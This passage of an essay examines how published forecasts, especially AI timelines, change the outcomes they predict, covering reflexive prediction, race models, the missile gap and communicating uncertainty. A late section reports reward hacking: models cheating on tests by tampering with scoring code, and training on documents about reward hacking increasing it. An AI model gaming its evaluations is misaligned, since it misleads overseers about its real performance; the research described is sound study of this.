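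The general proof works the same way. If we plot the outcome against the published forecast, the curve starts on or above the line where the two are equal, because the outcome can't be lower than the lowest possible forecast. It ends on or below that line, because the outcome can't be higher than the highest possible forecast. If the curve is unbroken, it must meet the line somewhere.

Finding that point is much harder than proving it exists. The forecaster has to know how people react, and *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster also has to know how far they believe the forecast. If people in the example move their expectations only halfway from 20 years towards the published number, the correct public forecast is 15.3 years. A forecaster who assumes people will fully believe the forecast and publishes 14.3 years will be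 about ten months too early.

An accurate public forecast can also do harm. Publishing the forecast of 14.3 brings the technology forward by 1.7 years compared with publishing nothing, which is harmful if people need that time to make the technology safe.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used it more narrowly, for a false belief that leads people to make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) quotes his definition. A bank run is a standard example. The technology forecast in the example is only partly self-fulfilling, because the technology was coming anyway and the forecast just makes it arrive sooner.

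### When a warning prompts prevention

People may also respond to a forecast by delaying the technology. Suppose they do more to delay a dangerous technology when they think it is close, so that it arrives after 22 years minus half the number of years they expect. If they expect 20 years, they do little and it arrives in 12. If a forecaster publishes 12, they do more and it arrives in 16. The forecast was right about what would have happened without publication, but it would fail even the lenient 30% test that Fye and colleagues used. In this example, only a forecast of about 14.7 years would come true if published.

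In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and the city survives. Jonah is angry at this outcome, but his forecast was a great success if we compare what happened with what would have happened had he said nothing.

Suppose a disaster would cost 100 and has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts. A government can cut that chance to 15% at a cost of 10. If the forecaster stays silent and nobody acts, the expected cost is 60. If the forecaster publishes and the government acts, the expected cost is 25, so publishing reduces it by 35. But there is then an 85% chance that no disaster follows, in which case many people will call the 60% forecast wrong.

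When a government acts on a warning and the predicted harm does not occur, people who know that it acted should lose only a little trust in the warning. If they initially thought it equally likely that the warning was sound and that there was never any danger, the chance that it was sound falls from 50% to 46%. If nobody had acted, the chance would have fallen to 29%.

Sometimes no published probability can be correct. If the government in this example acts only on a forecast above 20%, publishing a higher number reduces the chance to 15%, and publishing 20% or less leaves it at 60%. The outcome jumps at 20%, so Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply. Grunberg later wrote in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct public prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. That is plausible where many people react at different thresholds. If the share of agencies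 that act rises steadily from none at a forecast of 0% to all at 60%, a published forecast of about 34% is correct.

But publishing 34% would be a mistake, because it leaves the chance of disaster at 34%, while publishing 60% cuts it to 15%. The forecaster can avoid choosing between accuracy and usefulness by publishing both conditional probabilities, 60% without action and 15% with it. Only one of the two will be tested, which makes it harder for the forecaster to build a track record.

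Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can also tempt them to publish a probability they know is wrong. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that the best-scoring forecast often differs from the event's actual probability once the forecast is published. For example, suppose the chance of an event is 24% plus 0.4 times the published probability. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the true chance is also 40%, and the average squared error is 0.24. Publishing 20% lowers the true chance to 32%, and the average squared error falls to 0.232 because rarer events are easier to predict.

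*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecast can be calibrated even after its publication affects the outcome, and still have the largest possible error. The simplest case is an event whose probability becomes whatever the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 50% would be calibrated but leave the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would also be calibrated and always be right.

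Prevention may also discourage forecasters from gathering evidence. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models a well-informed policymaker who counteracts upcoming changes, as a central bank does when it keeps inflation near 2%. A forecaster who expects this can predict 2% without much research. But the policymaker never reads the forecast, so we can infer little from the result about warnings that policymakers need.

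Whether a technology forecast speeds up or delays the event it predicts depends on who reacts to it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do (such as depositors in a bank run), from "hermits", who do the opposite (such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam). Companies racing for a technology resemble trackers, because each invests more if it expects the others to. Palacio-Vera finds that in a group made up entirely of trackers, a fully believed forecast can come true even if it had no basis.

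### Why people can rely too much on a public forecast

Trackers also have a reason to give a public forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act correctly but also want to act like everyone else. A company deciding when to build a factory for a new technology is in this position if it wants its timing to match both the technology's true arrival date and its competitors' plans.

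Each person in the model has some private information and sees one public signal. The public signal is evidence about both the truth and what everyone else has seen, so it is the better guide to what others will do. If the two sources are equally precise, someone who cares only about the truth gives each half the weight. Someone who cares three times as much about matching others as about the truth gives the public signal 80% of the weight. This is rational for each person, but everyone then shares the public signal's error, and much of their private information goes unused.

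The next table uses that three-quarters weight. Precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error, and the average squared error without a public signal is set to 1.

| Precision of public signal, relative to private information | Error when people also want to match others | Error if they cared only about the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 1.33 | 0.89 |
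| Half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A weak public signal therefore makes people's decisions worse by a third, although it contains real information and nobody has misunderstood it.

Many people took this as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the same model mostly supports openness. Making a public signal more precise does harm only if the signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information and people care more about matching others than about the truth. A central bank spends far more on studying the economy than any private forecaster, so its information is very unlikely to be that imprecise. If public and private information are equally precise, publishing is always better than silence.

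In their response to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that the threshold can be much higher than one-eighth when the choice is between publishing and saying nothing. It is half in the table, and it approaches equal precision as people care more about matching others. They added that a public signal that shares errors with what people already believe can be worse than a less precise but independent one.

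Svensson's premise is weaker for technology forecasts. An outside forecaster may know much less than the companies building the technology, which have seen their unreleased systems. But a school board or pension fund knows very little about AI, so even a rough forecast is probably more precise than its own guess. So the same forecast could mislead experts who copy each other and help almost everyone else.

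The second point from Morris and colleagues applies to AI timelines, because a survey of experts who have read earlier forecasts will partly reflect those forecasts. The harm is probably smaller in practice than in the theory, since people in laboratory versions of the game give the public signal less weight than the model predicts.

### Races in which information changes the risk

Companies or countries in a race may match each other's investment, which is fairly harmless, but they may also match each other's risks, for instance by skipping safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

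Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

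Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the risk when no team knows any capability, when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
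| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk of disaster is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has an even chance of winning without taking risks, so it has less reason to take them. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut corners on safety, and the risk is high only when the winner is weak too. If everything is public, the leader's choice depends on the size of its lead. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger created by this added knowledge an information hazard.

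The third row shows that public knowledge can also reduce risk. When teams are less hostile to each other, a team that sees it is well behind gives up sooner, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a "decisiveness" parameter for how much a lead improves the chance of winning. At zero, luck alone decides the race, and as the parameter rises, the leader becomes more likely to win.

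When luck plays a larger part in who wins, teams have less reason to cut corners, because giving up safety improves their chances only slightly. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a team wins about 65% of the time if its lead equals a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping all safety. Below 6, publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private, because rivals compete less when they can see that they are far apart. Openness therefore does most harm when hostile rivals are close together and a small lead nearly settles the race, and it helps when luck matters more or one rival is far ahead.

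These results don't apply directly to a timeline, which doesn't reveal any team's capability, but a timeline can change how decisive rivals think the race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published their work on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending on the bomb then rose to 0.4% of US national income by 1944, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that caution declined. A confident AI forecast that describes a clear path to a decisive advantage could have a similar effect, but one with a wide range of dates and paths probably would not.

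Emery-Xu and colleagues match four historical cases to their model, including South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which set off no race. They chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases aren't a test of it. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### The missile gap

One of their cases began with a wrong technology forecast. In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviets to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the CIA expected 100. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that they had deployed two by the end of 1960. In 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*,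 later published by the US State Department).

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the United States would conclude it was far behind and give up. Because he offered no proof, American leaders could only guess at the gap, and they hurried to close it. The United States had 40 missiles by 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965.

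It is hard to say how much of this build-up the forecasts caused. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968 draft) concluded that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it. It attributed the crisis to real Soviet progress and to the public habit of comparing what the Soviets might build with what the United States planned to build. The agency was judging its own work, but its account is plausible, because a satellite overhead would have alarmed Americans even without a forecast.

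The estimates were secret, but politicians and journalists argued over them in public, so the forecasters got the benefits of neither secrecy nor openness. Spy planes had photographed how few missiles the Soviets had, but according to the National Park Service, the government couldn't correct the error publicly without revealing what its surveillance could detect. Richard Nixon kept the secret during the 1960 election and narrowly lost to John F. Kennedy, whose party had campaigned on the supposed missile gap.

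The forecasters knew the two sides would react to each other. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the US State Department, called its figures for later years "highly tentative", partly because Soviet plans would depend on what the United States built.

Later forecasts, by contrast, were usually too low. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 forecasts by US defence secretaries with what the Soviet Union eventually deployed. The number deployed was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and above the top of it in 42. Exaggerated forecasts therefore can't explain the whole arms race. The Soviet Union may have built so much partly in response to the American build-up, in which case the false forecast of 1957 helped to produce a real Soviet force a decade later. But the Soviet Union may also have had its own reasons.

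### Chip makers and voters

The chip industry used a forecast as a schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. From the 1990s the industry's trade association published roadmaps that listed what chip makers would need to keep up that pace, and by when.

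A shared schedule was valuable because a new generation of chips requires new lenses, chemicals and machines from many companies at once, and a supplier that is ready two years early has no customers. Coordinating on the public signal was therefore useful to society, unlike in Morris and Shin's model, where matching others brings no social benefit. The roadmap may also have increased competition. In the late 1990s, new generations came about every two years instead of the expected three, and a common explanation is that each company tried to beat a schedule that all its rivals had read.

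Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the chip industry's roadmaps also included problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, and publishing a target date did not solve them. The international roadmap ended in 2016, as it became harder and more expensive to shrink chips and fewer companies could afford to try. Nobody can say how much the roadmaps sped up progress, because there was no chip industry without them to use as a comparison.

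The wording of a forecast can change people's behaviour even if the underlying prediction is the same. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) gave people election forecasts showing either a candidate's projected vote share or probability of winning. Probabilities made people more certain of the result. In a game where voting cost money, people voted less often when the probabilities were more lopsided, while changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

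*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for this kind of reaction. If a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning without a forecast, publishing 90% reduces the chance to 64%, because supporters stay at home. A published forecast of about 78% would match the resulting chance of winning. The strength of the reaction is an assumption, and real voters probably react less. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a mostly conceptual paper on prediction markets, reports earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts mixed and often overstated.

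Nechepurenko argues that donors, journalists and party leaders react more strongly to prediction-market odds than voters do. After Joe Biden's poor debate in June 2024, the market odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to 50% within a day, and people deciding whether to support him could see that number. The debate might have had the same result without the published odds. But if Nechepurenko is right, a technology forecast may matter even though few people read it, as long as those few control a lot of money or policy. A forecast can also be influential without being accurate. The most visible of the prediction markets on the 2024 elections was the least accurate.

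### Do AI forecasts attract money and rivals?

For AI, the main worry is that forecasts of powerful systems make people want to build them first. A forecast that AI will soon do most work gives investors reason to expect enormous returns and governments reason to fear that a rival might build it first. Even a warning can attract builders, because people who forecast danger usually have to argue that AI will be powerful.

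There is some evidence that publishing forecasts has changed what other actors do. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of disaster from AI, had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but he was well placed to know. Forecasts also reach governments. The US vice-president said in 2025 that he had read the forecast AI 2027.

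Even a small acceleration matters if most people are unprepared. In the cost-loss example, where the event would cause a loss of 100, a user who hears "soon" and prepares gains 7.4. If publishing raises the chance of the event by one percentage point, each unprepared person loses 1 on average. With ten unprepared people for each prepared one, a rise of 0.74 points cancels the benefit. If publishing instead leads to prevention that lowers the chance by 0.74 points, the benefit doubles.

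*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay by Paul Christiano, argues that sharing information about the abilities and limits of existing AI systems, including test results, does much more good than harm. Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made what he called a wild guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

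He gave several reasons. Companies that underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. People who build AI already know roughly what it can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. And many people are already pushing AI forward as fast as they can, so each additional person persuaded adds less.

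He also argued that speeding up progress now can slow it later, because it uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise make in a rush. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day through better AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks in many steps, would slow it by half a day later. The gain and loss would then be equal if a day close to powerful AI is worth twice as much as a day now. He considered a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. If it were 0.2 days, a day close to powerful AI would have to be worth five times as much as a day now for the gain and loss to be equal.

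This argument is weaker for forecasts that attract money to the whole industry. Christiano notes that the average time given back across all kinds of progress must be zero, because speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. He estimates that the figure for more and better computer hardware is well below zero. A forecast that persuades investors to pay for new chip factories may therefore bring powerful AI closer than one that inspires a better agent.

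Events since then have also weakened one of his supporting arguments. He thought agents built from language models were unusually safe, and that they might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their goals. In June 2025 METR, the evaluator that grew out of the team he was advising, reported that recent models were cheating on its tests, for example by tampering with the code that scored them. So faster progress on agents now looks riskier than he assumed. But METR's report also supports his main argument, since outsiders learned of the problem from published test results.

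Critics of openness can also point to the people involved. In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. People who measure progress closely are well placed to profit from it. But this doesn't show that Epoch's publications sped up progress, because Mechanize's founders would have learned the same things by doing the research even if nobody had published it.

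A forecast is also a weaker signal than a test result, because others can check what a system does today but can't yet check a claim about 2030. Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 is therefore too generous for most forecasts. It is closest to right for a forecast that extends published measurements, since companies already have those measurements and learn little from the forecast, while officials may learn a lot. It is furthest off for a detailed account of how to build something rivals had not thought of, and in that case the forecaster has grounds to consider withholding the reasoning.

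A forecast's effect also depends on how much money is already in the field. When few people took powerful AI seriously, as in the years before OpenAI began, one persuasive forecast could help to create a company. Now that the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, another forecast probably changes investment much less. Governments are less committed, so forecasts could still lead them to be more cautious or to race.

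### Forecasts that AI systems learn from

Publishing forecasts about AI may also affect how AI models behave. Companies train language models on huge amounts of public text, including predictions about how AI will behave. A model trained on many stories of AI deceiving its makers might learn that this is what an AI does.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of reward hacking affects how often it does it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents, one saying that the company's model, Claude, was prone to reward hacking and the other saying that it rarely did this. The documents discussed cheating but did not demonstrate it. Models trained on the first set cheated more. Further training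 of the kind companies normally use removed the most blatant cheating, though some subtler effects could remain.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training several language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and their training data contained different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The researchers then gave the models descriptions of situations and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. More text about misbehaving AI led to more bad choices, while adding text about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

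These experiments show that predictions about AI can be self-fulfilling in a way Grunberg and Modigliani could not have had in mind. But they don't show that any one forecast does noticeable harm, because the researchers added far more text than a single author could write. As an invented example, suppose a 50,000-word scenario appears in a thousand copies and summaries of the same length, and a company trains a model on ten trillion tokens (pieces of words). The scenario would make up less than 0.001% of the training text, which would also include a century of science fiction about rebellious robots.

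The risk also depends on the content. A scenario with a scheming AI as a main character gives a model behaviour to copy, but a timeline that puts a 50% chance on some milestone by 2035 does not. Companies can leave such scenarios out of the training data or add texts about AI that behaves well. Either would have much smaller drawbacks than having every forecaster keep quiet about the danger, which would deprive human readers of the warning.

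## How to choose the audience, form and revision of a forecast

A forecaster can avoid many of these drawbacks by limiting who receives the forecast or changing what it contains. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publishing AI research is not "all or nothing", because a laboratory can choose what to release, to whom and when. Forecasters have similar choices, and each involves a tradeoff.

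| Form of release | Cost it lowers | Benefit it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Speeding up the event or starting a race | Outside criticism, and help for everyone who wasn't briefed |
| Draft for limited circulation | Errors that early readers can catch | Reach and time |
| Probability without the sensitive reasoning | Information hazard | Readers' ability to check the forecast |
| Full model with code | Hidden mistakes | Secrecy, and a message that is easy to grasp |
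| Range | False precision | A clear answer for some users |
| Conditional forecast | Blame when people prevent the event | A test of the condition that didn't occur |
| Scenario | Readers' failure to picture what a number means | Accuracy, since most of the details will be wrong |

### When to hold something back

A private briefing makes sense when a few people can act on the forecast and publishing it could make the event more likely. Suppose 100 users would each gain 7.4 by preparing, as in the cost-loss example, and another 1,000 people will not prepare and would each lose 100 if the event happened. Publishing reaches all 100 users, for a total gain of 740, but each percentage point it adds to the chance of the event raises the others' expected losses by 1,000 in total. A briefing that reaches only 20 of the users and doesn't affect the chance of the event is worth 148. Publishing is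 better only if it raises that chance by less than about 0.6 percentage points.

Briefings also leak. The missile-gap estimates were secret, but politicians still campaigned on them without the evidence that would have corrected them.

If only the reasoning is dangerous, the forecaster can publish the probability and keep the argument private. In an online debate about secrecy and AI timelines, one participant worried that explaining why two technologies would soon work well together might prompt someone to combine them. Another suggested publishing the full probability distribution, stating how much of it rested on undisclosed arguments, and explaining the rest, such as base rates. This second participant thought that with too much secrecy, safety researchers would each have to work out the same arguments, probably with more mistakes, and outsiders would take the field less seriously. Forecasts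 are wrong so often that a hidden argument is probably less useful to a rival than its author believes.

But rivals can learn something even from a bare number. The first participant gave the example of the Soviet Union, which saw that American claims about the Space Shuttle saving money were implausible, inferred that it had a secret use, and built its own shuttle to be ready. If a well-informed laboratory published a surprisingly early date, rivals might likewise start looking for the reason. A reviewer whom both sides trust could partly solve this problem by reading the hidden reasoning and saying publicly whether it supports the number.

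Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A forecaster could do the same and later prove what they had predicted and when. A private forecast helps no user in the meantime, but the forecaster can build a track record without publishing anything dangerous. They would need to announce how many forecasts they have stored, because otherwise they could store ten and reveal only the one that came true.

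Timing matters too, because a forecaster can delay publication but can't undo it. Suppose publishing has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30 because of an unnoticed problem. Publishing at once then has an expected value of 2. If a month of review would catch two-thirds of such problems in time to stop publication, and the delay reduces the expected value by 1, reviewing first has an expected value of 5. Publishing at once is better only if the delay reduces the expected value by more than 4, as it might when users face a deadline that month.

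### Ajeya Cotra's draft report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried a limited release of her forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used a method called biological anchors, which draws on comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

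Cotra (2020) posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the online forum LessWrong on 18 September and asked readers for comments. She linked to the report but asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting only its main charts on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might well contain errors. She had written most of it before July, and many of the inputs were still changing.

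Cotra published the full draft without restricting who could read it, and asked people to be careful about how they passed it on.

She also released the model as Python code. The research organisation Ought connected the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so readers could see other people's estimates of the inputs. One reader, in a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, thought the model's flexibility was the report's great strength. Someone who believed a shortage of data would hold AI back more than a shortage of computing power could put that belief into the model and get a different date.

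The draft soon spread beyond its first readers. Two newsletters linked to it within four weeks, and in December someone copied the post to a second forum with Cotra's permission. Well over a hundred posts and comments link to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) said the supposedly informal report was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Epoch AI said that year that it ran to more than 200 pages with the appendices and was "still just a draft". Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) called it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

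Calling the report a draft therefore did little to limit its influence. It is hard to tell whether people followed the request about charts, and the report's length may have done more than the request to discourage casual sharing. Careful readers could at least learn from the request which parts to distrust.

Cotra also got a lot of criticism, which is the main reason to circulate a draft. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* announces a review that David Roodman wrote in April 2020, five months before the draft appeared online. The review was added to a public folder of reviews in 2022. Publishing such reviews with the forecast would have let its first readers see the objections too.

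Cotra did not try to model events that might halt normal AI research. A reader later objected that her dates would look bad in hindsight if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, but added that they would not be misleading if she said at the start that they assumed no such delay. A forecaster who can't estimate the chance of regulation can still make a useful conditional forecast, but has to state the condition in the same sentence as the date.

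### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Forecasters often fear that people will trust them less if they admit how uncertain they are. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure. Others also saw a minimum and maximum, or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

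| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with minimum and maximum | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in the source, while the sentence reduced both. Across four experiments combined, however, a range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for a sentence. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

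Writing out the central estimate and both ends of the range seems safest. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure had little effect on trust, but writing the same range as "±99,000" reduced trust by about half a point. So did giving the range without the central figure. The ± sign did not significantly reduce trust in a later experiment on migration, so the difference between the two formats may not be reliable.

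The fifth experiment surveyed 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. One version gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range noticed the extra uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much.

All of these figures describe the past or present. People may be less tolerant of a forecaster who says a technology will arrive between 2028 and 2060, or more tolerant because they know nobody can see the future.

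In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event with an adviser's help. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, people disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added the word "probably".

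People may like an adviser without following the advice, so the same researchers then tested whether people follow advice more when it includes a range. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 further studies, with 17,615 participants, that paid people for accurate predictions, mostly about sport. Participants made a prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. For example, some were told only that two football teams would score 45 points in total, while others were also told that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range helps people see when their own guess is unreasonable.

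These ranges came from past games or betting odds and were well calibrated. Technology forecasters can't promise such calibration, and a range does harm if it makes people more willing to follow bad advice.

### What happens to trust after an unlikely event

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, measured how people feel when a forecast seems to have failed, which none of those studies did. In the first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's estimate of the chance that lava would reach a certain distance, given as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated how much they trusted the expert and how knowledgeable the expert seemed, then learned that the lava had reached that distance and rated the expert again.

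The expert lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" alone and least with "20%" alone. Order also mattered when the expert used both, since putting the word before the number did more damage than using the number alone. Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening, so they are more surprised when it does. In two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people, an expert who gave a range of 10–30% or 15–25% lost about as much credibility as one who said 20%. The wording had little effect on whether people would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance.

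Giving a probability as a number seems to protect a forecaster's credibility when an event they called unlikely happens, as when AI solves a problem years before most people expected. It may not help when an event they called likely fails to occur. An earlier paper, Jenkins, Harris and Lark's *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, found that the format made no difference in that case.

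Other researchers repeated the test with advice about shares and included cases in which the unlikely event did not happen. In those cases, the adviser who had said "unlikely" gained more credibility than the one who had given a number. In the larger of their two experiments, with 601 people, the adviser who gave a number was ahead by 0.80 standard deviations if the event happened, and the one who said "unlikely" was ahead by 0.46 if it didn't. An event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times in four, so over many such forecasts an adviser would gain slightly more credibility by saying "unlikely".

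Forecasters should still use numbers, because users need them to make decisions. In the same experiment, people took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance on average, but the researchers meant 25%. A user who finds preparing worthwhile only above a 40% chance would have prepared when it wasn't worth it.

### Should very uncertain forecasters give precise probabilities?

Some people object that precise probabilities claim too much knowledge. Even a wide range for the arrival date, such as an 80% range of 2028 to 2050, still comes from one exact distribution, they argue. They would prefer imprecise probabilities, where the forecaster says that the chance of arrival by 2035 is between 10% and 30% without choosing a number within that range.

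One critic of AI timeline models describes trying to decide whether the median for some quantity should be 40 or 50, and finding no good reason to prefer either. The critic thinks an honest forecaster in this position should report the whole interval, but still rejects a median of 2060 as unreasonable because AI progress is too fast.

Forecasters' accounts give this view some support. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that her probabilities at the time of the report had "bounced around quite a lot". If a forecaster would give 15% on Monday and 22% on Thursday, publishing "17%" implies more precision than the forecast has.

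Defenders of modelling agree that nobody knows the inputs precisely. They argue that a model with exact inputs is still the clearest way to explain a forecast's reasoning, and that others can change the inputs. One critic replies that someone with imprecise beliefs would explain them more clearly by publishing an imprecise forecast, which can still contain numbers.

The strongest argument for a single number is that users have to decide. If the forecast is 10–30%, a user whose threshold for preparing is 5% should prepare, and one whose threshold is 40% shouldn't. A user whose threshold is 20% can't tell from the range whether to prepare and has to pick a number, usually knowing less than the forecaster. If the forecaster considers 10% and 30% equally plausible, the right figure for a single decision is 20%. A believer in imprecise probabilities would say there is no basis for weighting the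 two equally, but the user still has to decide whether to prepare.

A single number is also easier to score than a range. Someone who forecasts 10–30% can later point to whichever end looks better, and a range as wide as 1–99% can never be wrong.

A range contains information that a single number leaves out. Suppose the forecaster says 20% but expects next year's test results to move the estimate to either 10% or 30%. A user with a threshold of 25% should wait for the results if they can. If the forecaster were confident that the estimate would stay near 20%, waiting would be pointless.

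It is usually best to publish both one rounded number, for decisions and scoring, and the range that other reasonable assumptions would give. For the invented window from 2028 to 2035, the forecaster could write "about 45%, and between 39% and 50% on other reasonable assumptions", which is short enough to quote. In experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, people judged experts about equally credible whether they gave one number or a range, which suggests that credibility is not a reason to prefer either format.

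### What to settle before release

The written definition of the milestone should name a backup source for judging whether it has been reached, in case the first source disappears. It should also settle a few borderline cases, such as a proof that a person and an AI found together. These details are much easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit.

The forecaster should also choose a scoring rule in advance, because different rules can give very different impressions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 0.1%:

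| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |

If an event happens, the Brier score rates earlier forecasts of 10% and 0.1% as almost equally bad. The logarithmic score shows a large difference between them, which is appropriate if users could have prepared cheaply for a 10% risk and would have ignored a 0.1% one. But under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes the overall score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are.

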